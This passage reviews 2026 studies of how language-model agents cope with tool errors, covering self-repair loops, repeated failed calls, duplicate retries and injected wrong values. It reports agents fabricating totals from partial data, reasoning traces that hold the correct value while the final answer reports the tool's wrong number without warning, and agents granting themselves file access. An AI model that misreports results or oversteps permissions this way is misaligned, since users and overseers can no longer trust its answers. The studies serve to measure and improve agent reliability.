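Even an accurate traceback can lead to a wrong repair. Suppose a script asks a patient table for a column called `weight`, and the table has only `weight_lb` and `weight_kg`. Python reports that `weight` doesn't exist, but not which column should replace it. The model picks `weight_lb` and reruns the script, which now returns 154 without an exception. That answer is wrong if the task called for kilograms.

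The closest measurements come from coding tests, where researchers can detect hidden mistakes because they know the right outputs. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models repair their own Python functions and sorted the failures by type. The models repaired about 77% of name errors but only about 45% of assertion errors. Assertion errors occur when the code runs but its output fails a test, so without the tests they would have been silent failures.

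In nearly a quarter of the name-error cases, the model never arrived at a correct function. Some of those functions may have kept crashing. Others may have run and returned wrong values, and a loop that stopped at the first run without an exception would have accepted them. A revision can also break working code, so *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) measures both improvements and regressions.

The same work cites a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models often fail to find an error they could correct if told its location. A traceback gives the model a location, though the mistake is sometimes several lines earlier. The model gets no traceback when code runs without raising an error but computes the wrong result.

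### How much does each further attempt help?

Early results on self-repair were mixed. Self-Debug (Chen et al., 2023) showed that models could fix some of their own bugs when they saw the results of running the code. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2024) then found that self-repair helped GPT-4 but often didn't help GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse. They also found that independent new attempts could work better than repairs for the same amount of computation.

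Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them improved. The table shows the average share of problems they had solved after each round on two standard sets of short programming problems.

| Test set | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
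| MBPP (257 problems) | 66.0% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

On MBPP, the first repair fixed 45% of the remaining failures, the second 19%, the third 13% and the fourth 4%. These rates are far from the constant chance of success that the simplest retry calculation assumes. The problems left after each round are harder for the model, and it may also keep to its earlier approach.

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over ten repairs. They ran four software tools and a simple chat baseline with three inexpensive models. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the seventh. The tools write, test and translate code, so a loop that calls databases or web services could behave differently.

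**A large gain from the first repair may only reflect requirements that were missing from the first prompt.** Kiecker and colleagues tested two versions of one tool, OpenCodeInterpreter. When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 4.6%. When the model received test results only after it had failed, the first repair raised the number by 871%. From the third repair on, the two versions behaved similarly. Most of the 871% gain therefore came from information that the first prompt could have included.

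The same effect probably inflates Arimbur's figures, because the models it tested also began with only a description of the function and saw test errors afterwards. Arimbur used the same tests to guide and score the repairs, so a repair that passed the tests without being generally correct would count as a success.

This suggests an easy way to improve tool-calling agents. If a wrapper accepts only kilograms or a certain date format, the developer should state that in the tool's definition instead of leaving the model to learn it from a failed call.

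### When do tests give better feedback?

A test can catch a program that runs without an error but gives the wrong result, which a traceback alone can't do. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that a repair loop should help because it gives the model outside evidence that its program is wrong, and that the model gains nothing from simply seeing the program again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a failing test as an executable counterexample.

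The evidence from small models is less encouraging. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight attempts at each problem. Depending on the condition, the model saw its failed program with the real feedback from running it, saw the program with placebo feedback that carried no such information, or started afresh each time. Real feedback beat the placebo by at most 2.6 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant at any model size. Merely seeing the failed program lowered the success rate of the two smaller models by 6 to 7 points compared with starting afresh.

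*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for robot control. Models recovered from 89.7% of failures when they received a short, relevant instruction, but from only 25.0% and 21.4% in two conditions that involved editing the earlier program. Those two conditions also changed the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the old code. The exact diagnosis seemed to matter little, since an instruction for a different type of failure worked about as well as the matching one.

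Tests are still useful despite these results. Every condition in the small-model study used them to decide when to stop, so even the models that started afresh benefited from them. Without a test, an agent can't tell which of eight attempts to keep.

The programming benchmarks supply tests, but a doctor who asks for one patient's clearance doesn't provide an expected answer to test against. A model can write its own tests, but according to the survey, these are often noisy and tied to the incorrect code they accompany. For example, if a model's code wrongly gives the calculator a weight in pounds, its test will use pounds too.

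When agents use a tool repeatedly, developers can test the agent's code on a patient whose clearance they know and reject the code if it doesn't return the right number. This test would catch a wrong formula or an unwanted conversion, but not a mistake in the next patient's data. To catch that, the wrapper needs to check the actual inputs, for example by requiring a unit field.

### Why small models repeat the call that just failed

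Agent software usually adds a failed call and its error message to the conversation so that the model will avoid repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this works on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test simulated an office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and the like. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced typical mistakes such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail.

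Gumaan calls the difference the corrective gain:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + failure)

Here a is the faulty call, C is the conversation before the attempt, and "failure" is the record of the call and its error message. G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38. This means that the record made each token of the faulty call about 2.8 times as likely on average.

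Gumaan also compared four possible next calls: the faulty one, the right one and two other wrong ones. The faulty call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When the models always wrote their most likely token, they reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. Three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all of these exact repeats. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B produced none, although their corrective gain was also negative.

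To find out why models repeat faulty calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the faulty call in the conversation alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The wording of the error made little difference, and neither a shorter message nor a longer one with a hint about the correct argument clearly helped. Error messages that quoted the faulty call made repetition slightly more likely. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the traceback made the models less likely to repeat the failed program, but having that program's text in the conversation had a far stronger effect in the opposite direction.

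Replacing the failed call in the conversation with a short description of what went wrong eliminated 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call left the effect almost unchanged.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself under six conditions, with up to six steps per task.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
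|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete all trace of the failure | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure from the conversation caused the most repetition. The model always output its most likely next token, so it wrote the same call when given the same conversation. Starting afresh worked well in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, presumably because random sampling made the new attempts different.

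The remedies that reduced repetition didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run with exact repeats blocked, the model kept making the same faulty call, adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, but with it the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for that gain. The experiment used 24 tasks and one very small model, so the gain may not carry over to other agents.

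Within each model family, the effect weakened as model size increased. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out a single model can shift it to between 20 and 79 billion.

Much larger models also have trouble after failures, though not necessarily for the same reason. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected moments from real agent sessions at which a deployed model had behaved badly, and asked nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to take the next step. A panel of three models graded the responses. The nine models passed 25.0% of the time when the right response was to change approach after repeated failures, and 40.9% of the time when an error message already specified the correction. When a background job had failed and they needed to read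 its log before changing anything or retrying, they passed 0.6% of the time.

Min and colleagues chose situations where a model had already made a mistake, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Models can also fail without repeating the failed call. Across all the behaviours in the study, 57% of failed responses avoided the original mistake but still didn't meet the graders' requirements. The results do show that even a strong model may not take a good next step after a clear error message.

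### Retrying a call that has already changed something

Repeating a calculation wastes time at worst, but repeating a call that sends an email, charges a card or orders a blood test can carry out the action twice. The main danger is a timeout, when the agent gets no answer within the allowed time. The agent sees the same error whether the request never arrived or the server carried it out and the reply was lost.

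When a model calls tools with code, rerunning a failed script can repeat actions that have already taken effect. Suppose a script orders a blood test and then crashes while formatting the confirmation. The traceback is accurate, but the order has gone through. If the model fixes the formatting and runs the whole script again, it will order a second test. Before retrying, the model needs to work out which lines have already taken effect, which can be difficult if the script made many calls at once.

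A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request. If the server receives the same key twice, it doesn't perform the action again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends recording the intended action and its identifier before sending the request. If the agent crashes, its replacement can then retry under the same identifier.

Models don't always use these keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested decisions after timeouts on four simulated software tasks. Each decision was checked against every situation that fitted what the model had seen, so a risky retry couldn't pass by luck. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when another key in the prompt was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key", even though the rules for using the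 keys were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly in all 40.

If a tool doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the first call worked before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that does this automatically, and it significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting. But the check can be wrong if it reads outdated information.

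In the simulations in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), whether an agent can safely retry an action can depend on details of the tool's definition. One tool publishes posts on four social networks and accepts an idempotency key, but only Mastodon honours it. The agent can look for a post on Weibo, but new posts may take three minutes to appear, so an agent that checks too early could publish a duplicate. On X, the agent can't list recent posts at all. The study gave some agents rules for such cases. Under these rules, an agent that can't confirm that an irreversible action failed should report the outcome as uncertain or ask a person to decide, rather than repeat the action.

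## Experiments with tools that return wrong values

When a tool returns a wrong value without an error message, the agent has to notice the problem itself. Researchers study this with fault injection, in which they alter a working tool's result and check whether the wrong value reaches the agent's final answer. This is faster than waiting for real tools to fail, which would require researchers to know the right answer every time.

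### The broken calculator

The method goes back at least to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each prompt included a calculator's output, so the models didn't call the calculator themselves. In the broken version, the output had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the model might see 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

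| Model | Best score without a calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with none. The comparison slightly overstates the drop, because the scores without a calculator come from the best of three prompts. GPT-3.5 scored 85.3% without a calculator when its prompt included worked examples, but only 61.0% when asked directly. With the broken calculator it scored 22.7%, far below both.

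Warning the models that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53% and GPT-4's from 76% to 82%, but didn't help Command-R.

The models were better at recognising errors than at correcting them. Sun and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the results correctly and GPT-4 judged 92% correctly. But after a warning, the smaller models also rejected many correct results. Errors that changed more characters were easier to detect, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less. All five models missed far more errors when the right answer was above a million.

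### An interpreter that prints the wrong number

Those models are now old, and they only read a result that someone else had supplied. In September 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer models that wrote and ran their own Python. The test had 300 problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After the code ran, a program replaced every number o in the printed output with

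o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o / r,  where r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error, and s is either 1 or −1, so half of the values also had the wrong sign. In the main condition, p ranged from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so about half of its values were below 10. For the doctor's clearance calculation with p = 10, the interpreter would print 77 or 63.6, possibly with a minus sign, instead of 70.

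The program used the same factor for every call on a given problem, so rerunning the code produced the same wrong number. An agent could still discover the fault by testing a sum it knew, since 2 + 2 would print as 4.4 with a factor of 1.1. But to get the right answer, it had to do the arithmetic itself or work out the factor and divide by it.

Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent gives the injected wrong value as its final answer. The override rate is the same share among problems that the model solves without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows results for some of the 14 models.

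| Model | Correct without a tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Mean of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the range in adoption rates. Muse Glimmer, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano all solve about 93% or 94% of the problems unaided, but GPT-5.4 nano adopted wrong values about twelve times as often as Muse Glimmer. Making the errors much larger, so that results were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, lowered mean adoption only to 24.5%.

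**A wrong sign was much easier to catch than a wrong size.** Agents adopted 56.3% of the altered values that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The overall mean of 35.5% therefore depends on the share of signs reversed, which was set at half.

Adoption also varied by operation, from 13.0% for addition and 15.8% for remainders to 42.7% for multiplication, 48.0% for powers and 57.1% for logarithms. Seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of the altered powers. A power of a positive number can't be negative, and these rates are roughly what would result if the models rejected every negative value and accepted the rest. Logarithms can be negative, and GPT-OSS-120B adopted every altered logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

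These rates may not apply to other kinds of problems. In a further test with 871 word problems, where the altered values always had the right sign, seven of the models adopted only 21.5% of them on average. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 27.8%, compared with 77.1% of the values with the right sign in the main test. A word problem about prices or distances may give a model more to check a number against, or may lead it to work through the steps itself.

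### Doubting a value and reporting it anyway

An agent may adopt a wrong value because it never suspected a problem, or because it suspected one and deferred to the tool. Researchers can distinguish these cases in two Qwen models with extended reasoning because the models' full reasoning is available. Yang and colleagues took the runs in which these models adopted a wrong number and had another model read the reasoning that preceded the final answer.

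| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that adopted a wrong number | 355 | 173 |
| Reasoning mentions a conflict | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning includes the correct value | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Final answer warns the user | 0% | 6.9% |

The conflict figures include remarks about rounding and formatting, so they may overstate how often the models doubted the number. The runs in which a model wrote down the correct value and then reported the wrong one are stronger evidence of doubt. The two small GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict much less often, in 4% and 14% of such runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

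The prompt probably made the models more likely to accept wrong values, since it told them to use the tool to solve the problem. A model that follows this instruction strictly may treat the printed number as the required answer. Six models adopted the altered numbers 40.2% of the time when the tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. This difference doesn't show that models trust tools more than they trust people, because removing the tool also changed the task. Without an interpreter, a model has to do the calculation itself, so it has its own answer to compare with the user's.

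Yang and colleagues also found signs of the error inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations, using only runs in which the model accepted the result. It distinguished correct results from altered ones with a score of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using this signal to push the models towards doubt usually lowered adoption but did little for accuracy, and the strongest setting made all three models less accurate even when the tool was working.

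### What a verification prompt adds

Developers usually can't alter a model's activations, but they can easily add an instruction to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The "verify" version instructed the model to use a different kind of check, not just rerun the code, if the result conflicted with something it knew or could work out.

| Added instruction | Accuracy when the tool is right | Adoption when it is wrong |
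|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with your own knowledge | 100% | 31.2% |
| Verify a conflicting result in another way | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about any conflict | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The instructions to compare and to verify each prevented about a quarter of the adoptions, with no loss of accuracy when the interpreter worked. Verifying worked best for GPT-5.4 nano, cutting its adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while comparing worked best for GPT-5.4 mini, cutting its rate from 48.8% to 23.7%. Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer hardly changed.

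Yang and colleagues tested the largest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, only on web search and not on arithmetic. The web search test used 90 questions, with search results edited to support a plausible wrong answer. The four models adopted the wrong answer in 49% to 59% of the runs where they saw it. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the range was 33% to 40%. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would treat a wrong sum, because a model can redo a sum but can't work out by reasoning alone who holds an office today. A search result is also likely to be more recent than the model's training data.

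### Why the comparison needs a second attempt

An agent that follows a "please verify" prompt usually looks at the data again. If its answers improve, the prompt may have made it more careful, or the second look alone may have improved them. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) presents ToxicBench, a test that can distinguish between these two explanations.

The agents answer questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program runs the agent's tool call correctly, then changes the result but not the table. If Store B earned the most, with $450,000, the agent might be told that Store A earned $450,000. Only the store name is wrong, so a check for plausible amounts would miss the error, but the agent can still find the right answer in the table's rows. Other changes scale a total, swap the treatment and control groups, or supply an outdated description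 of a column.

The main test ran 118 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini in three agent frameworks (software that manages an agent's steps). The last column counts only runs in which an altered result reached the agent.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with altered results | Adopted the wrong answer without checking or flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
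| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The drop was probably larger in runs where the agent saw a wrong result, because in 14% to 26% of runs the agent never made a call that the program could alter. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, average success across the three frameworks fell from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4 mini.

In these runs the program altered only the first suitable result, and every later call returned correct values. An agent that started again would therefore see correct data even without being told to verify anything. Comparing a verification prompt with a single attempt would credit the prompt with improvement that came from calling the tools again. The fair control is a second attempt without the verification prompt, under the same limits on steps and output.

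Tao and Yin ran this comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. An automatic scorer marked the 118 tasks, and two people marked another set of 20.

| Method | 118 tasks, automatic scoring | 20 tasks, human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 80% |
| Ordinary second attempt | 100% | 100% |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 100% |
| Same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% | 95% |

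By the automatic scores, the second attempt seems to have been no help when the agent was given the verification prompt. The human scores suggest that much of this gap comes from the automatic scorer, which gave the verification prompt only 80% on the 20 tasks where people gave it 100%. Neither set of scores shows any advantage for asking the agent to verify. Seeing the first answer may also have biased the verifying agent, whereas the ordinary second attempt started without one. All three methods with a second attempt took about twice as long as a single attempt.

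### When the check is wrong too

Retrying works in this test because the fault disappears after one call. That is realistic for a temporary glitch but not for a bug in a tool's code, which would affect every call in the same way.

Tao and Yin used 24 questions about public datasets on penguins, cars and bicycle hire to compare agents that started afresh on a second attempt with agents that reviewed their earlier work. When the second attempt received correct data, the agents that started afresh were right in 48 of 48 runs, and those that reviewed their work were right in 47 of 48. When the program altered the relevant values again, both groups were wrong every time.

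In a larger experiment, the program altered each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%. Across 1,572 runs, there were 101 cases in which an agent checked a wrong answer and still adopted it. In 78 of these cases, every relevant check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, although it may not have been enough to settle the question. Even at 100%, the program altered only results that matched its target, so an agent could often print the original rows and work from those. On the numerical tasks, nearly all agents that received an altered result made a further check, but 11% to 27% of them, depending on the method, still adopted the wrong answer.

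An agent therefore needs a check that doesn't share the suspected fault. If the clearance calculator has a bug, the doctor's agent won't find it by calling the calculator again. It would find the bug by working through the Cockcroft-Gault formula itself with the patient's age, weight and creatinine. That wouldn't reveal a wrong creatinine value in the hospital's database, though, because both calculations would use it. Such checks are unusually easy in ToxicBench because its tables have at most 12 rows, which a model can read directly.

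### Silent and loud failures at the same point

ToxicBench compares wrong results with correct ones, but it can't show how much harder a plausible wrong value is to handle than an explicit error. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in nine e-commerce workflows, which include recommending products and suggesting topics. The experiment replayed a recorded run up to a chosen step, inserted the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error, and then had an agent continue. In one example of a wrong value, the profile tool labels a user's interest as "blockchain" because one video mentioned digital fan tokens, although the user mostly watches local football videos.

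The researchers did this at 167 points with ten models, including some larger than those in the arithmetic test.

| Model | Correct value | Silent error | Explicit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Range for all ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 27.7–40.3% | 50.7–56.4% |

Silent errors cut success rates roughly in half. Every model did better when the failure was explicit, but explicit errors still lowered each model's success rate by about 20 points or more.

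The agents noticed between 21% and 34% of the silent errors, meaning that they identified a problem and acted on it. Even then, they often didn't retry the tool that had produced the wrong value. Agents that noticed a problem and retried the tool completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed a problem but didn't retry it. Some of this difference may be due to easier cases. The test also favours retrying, because Zhang and colleagues made repeated calls return the correct value.

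Some agents recovered good data and still failed. One reconstructed the right timestamps, then redefined the period the user had asked about and selected the wrong comment. Others added claims that the corrected data didn't support.

**Agents' performance varied widely with the type of error.** They noticed 34% of errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, the highest rate for any type, but completed only 22% of those tasks. They did worst when a category was too broad or too narrow, noticing 10% of these errors and completing 14% of the tasks. They completed 51% of tasks in which the tool returned a similar but wrong entity, such as another product.

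According to a language model that assessed them, 87% of the 167 errors would change the workflow's result. The rest included an average watch time of 77 seconds instead of 64, which made no difference because the workflow only checked whether the figure was above 60.

Zhang and colleagues also tried instructing models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and consider whether to verify it. Three models noticed more errors and called the source tool again more often. GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often. The gains in completed tasks were small, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none.

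### Is it wrong to trust a calculator?

An agent that trusts Python over its own arithmetic is usually right to do so. In their list of the ways tools fail, Sun and colleagues include no faults in calculators and code interpreters themselves, only faults in what the model asks them to compute. A model that has learned to defer to an interpreter will do badly in an experiment that deliberately breaks the interpreter, even though deferring serves it well elsewhere.

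A short calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a model working alone is wrong on a share m of problems, the tool is wrong on a share e, and the errors are independent. The chance that only the tool is right is m(1 − e), and the chance that only the model is right is e(1 − m). The tool is therefore more likely than the model to be right whenever e is smaller than m. The 14 models in the arithmetic test were wrong on 14.7% of problems on their own. If the interpreter were wrong once in a thousand calls, it would be right in 99.4% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

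A high adoption rate is therefore not enough to show poor judgment. The override rate is meant to be stronger evidence, because it covers only problems the model can solve. But the model doesn't know which of its answers are right, and when it has an interpreter, it may adopt the tool's value without ever working out its own answer. The mean override rate (33.5%) is close to the mean adoption rate (35.5%), but this is uninformative because the models could solve about 85% of the problems, so the two rates are based mostly on the same runs.

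The comparison is more informative for search, where the models could answer only 55% of the questions unaided. Mean adoption across the 14 models was 68.0% and mean override was 56.4%, so knowing the answer gave them only a little protection.

The clearest mistakes are accepting outputs that can't be right, even from a tool that has always been reliable. A positive number raised to a power can't be negative, for example. In the search test, agents accepted answers taken from unrelated questions 12.6% of the time, and one edited result gave the German chancellor's name as "11". Failing to warn the user is also hard to defend. An agent that has worked out a different value could report the tool's number and add a sentence mentioning the disagreement.

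**None of these studies measured how often real tools return wrong values.** Yang and colleagues altered every successful calculation. Tao and Yin chose their tasks to cover different kinds of error, not to reflect how common each kind is. The workflows in *RITE* came from a working business, but the researchers inserted the errors. Audits of tools in use, covered later, are a better guide to how real tools fail.

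A wrong value from a working interpreter is also more likely to come from a mistake in the code than from the interpreter printing 77 when the code gives 70. If the model's code mistakenly uses a weight in pounds, a model that rereads the code may catch the error. In the arithmetic test, the model could detect the fault only from the result. The measured adoption rates could therefore be too high or too low for coding mistakes. They apply better to tools whose workings the agent can't see, such as a wrapper that converts units incorrectly.

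Whether a verification prompt is worth using also depends on how often tools are wrong. For web search, telling models to compare results with their own knowledge made them adopt wrong answers less often, by 5.3 points on matched questions, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were right. Even if every prevented adoption led to a right answer, the instruction would improve accuracy only when more than 38% of search results were wrong. For arithmetic, the same instruction did not measurably lower accuracy, so it could be worth the extra time even if faults are rare.

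## Experiments with partial data, failed calls and automatic checks

In the previous experiments, most of the altered values appeared in otherwise complete results. Tools can also return only part of the data, or none. Kaynar and colleagues compared these failures in RetryRealistic, a test environment that uses real files, databases and access permissions instead of canned error messages.

An agent in RetryRealistic has eight tools. Four read, write, list and find files, and the others run shell commands, query a database, contact a local web server and do arithmetic. There are 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranges from two to seven. Each task has a planned way to work around the failure.

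Each faulted run injects one of nine faults into one call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear half the time when the agent retries. The other six persist: a denied permission, a demand for credentials, a missing resource, a command that exits with an error, malformed output, and "partial success". Partial success drops rows from a result without an error message or, for some web responses, rescales the numbers, also without an error message.

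Four models did 2,100 faulted runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct answer and marked it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact), or an honest failure.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
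| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong value, so it includes errors that an agent would have made even with working tools. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault, but the paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers in those runs. The differences in rates between faults are therefore more informative than the overall rates.

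### Half the data, or none

Agents fabricated information in 38.3% of runs in which a tool call only partly succeeded, more than twice the rate for any other fault. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a revenue table, added them correctly and reported a total "across all rows" of $32,000. The right total was $48,750. The agent had received no error message about the missing rows.

The true risk from partial data is probably higher than 38.3%, because that rate counts all 307 runs where partial success took effect. These include 84 runs where it changed nothing, such as when the result had only one row.

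When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents reported the failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. They could rarely answer correctly because the test stopped them from changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%. Outside a test, an agent that grants itself access to a file may be breaking a rule, so reporting the failure could still be better.

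A follow-up on 27 tasks kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned.

| The tool returns | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| An explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. More agents found another route to the right answer when they received a denial, presumably because the denial made it clear that they needed one.

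The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but neither explains much.

The overall fabrication rate also depends on how often each fault occurs. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, estimated a realistic mix of faults from 57,240 discussion threads in public repositories of MCP tools. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the failures, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or hangs the rest. In RetryRealistic, partial and malformed data account for roughly 30% of runs. But people can only report the failures they notice, so silent failures are probably more common in practice than in these threads. When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in the proportions they had estimated, agents' average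 task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion.

### Does retrying prevent fabrication?

Kaynar and colleagues took the runs with persistent faults and counted how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed.

| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
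| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

Fabrication was concentrated among agents that hardly retried, but part of the apparent protection from retrying comes from how retries are counted in the table. A truncated result never visibly fails, so the 324 runs with partial success are all in the top row, even if the agent repeated the call. Without them, the fabrication rate in that row would be about 15%.

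Retrying can't have helped by fetching better data either, because persistent faults never clear. An agent that gets the same refusal three times has clearly noticed it, and noticing it may lead to an honest report. In runs where a tool denied permission or required credentials, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

Retries might matter most when a tool returns partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in the other 55 runs, which are too few to show whether repeating it helps. In this test, a repeated call would have returned the same damaged data.

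An agent that accepts faulty data hasn't necessarily ignored evidence, although Kaynar and colleagues blame the silent ingestion described earlier. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced 1,191 faulted runs in simulated shop and airline tasks to find out when contrary evidence appeared. In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this only by looking up the booking again. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In 27 of these, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the false information.

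### Noticing a problem and recovering from it

Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it, in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models worked through 24 tasks, each with several user requests. In the faulted runs, one call timed out, its tool became unavailable, one of its parameters was renamed, or it returned an altered value in the usual format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%.

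Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with an altered value. They also reported one in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some apparent detections may be false alarms. The rate for altered values is well above the rates in the e-commerce workflows described earlier, where detection also required acting on the error.

Kraishan measures recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with that of a fault-free run. The states matched in 60.4% of runs with an altered value, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. However, the measure misses errors that don't change the environment, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user.

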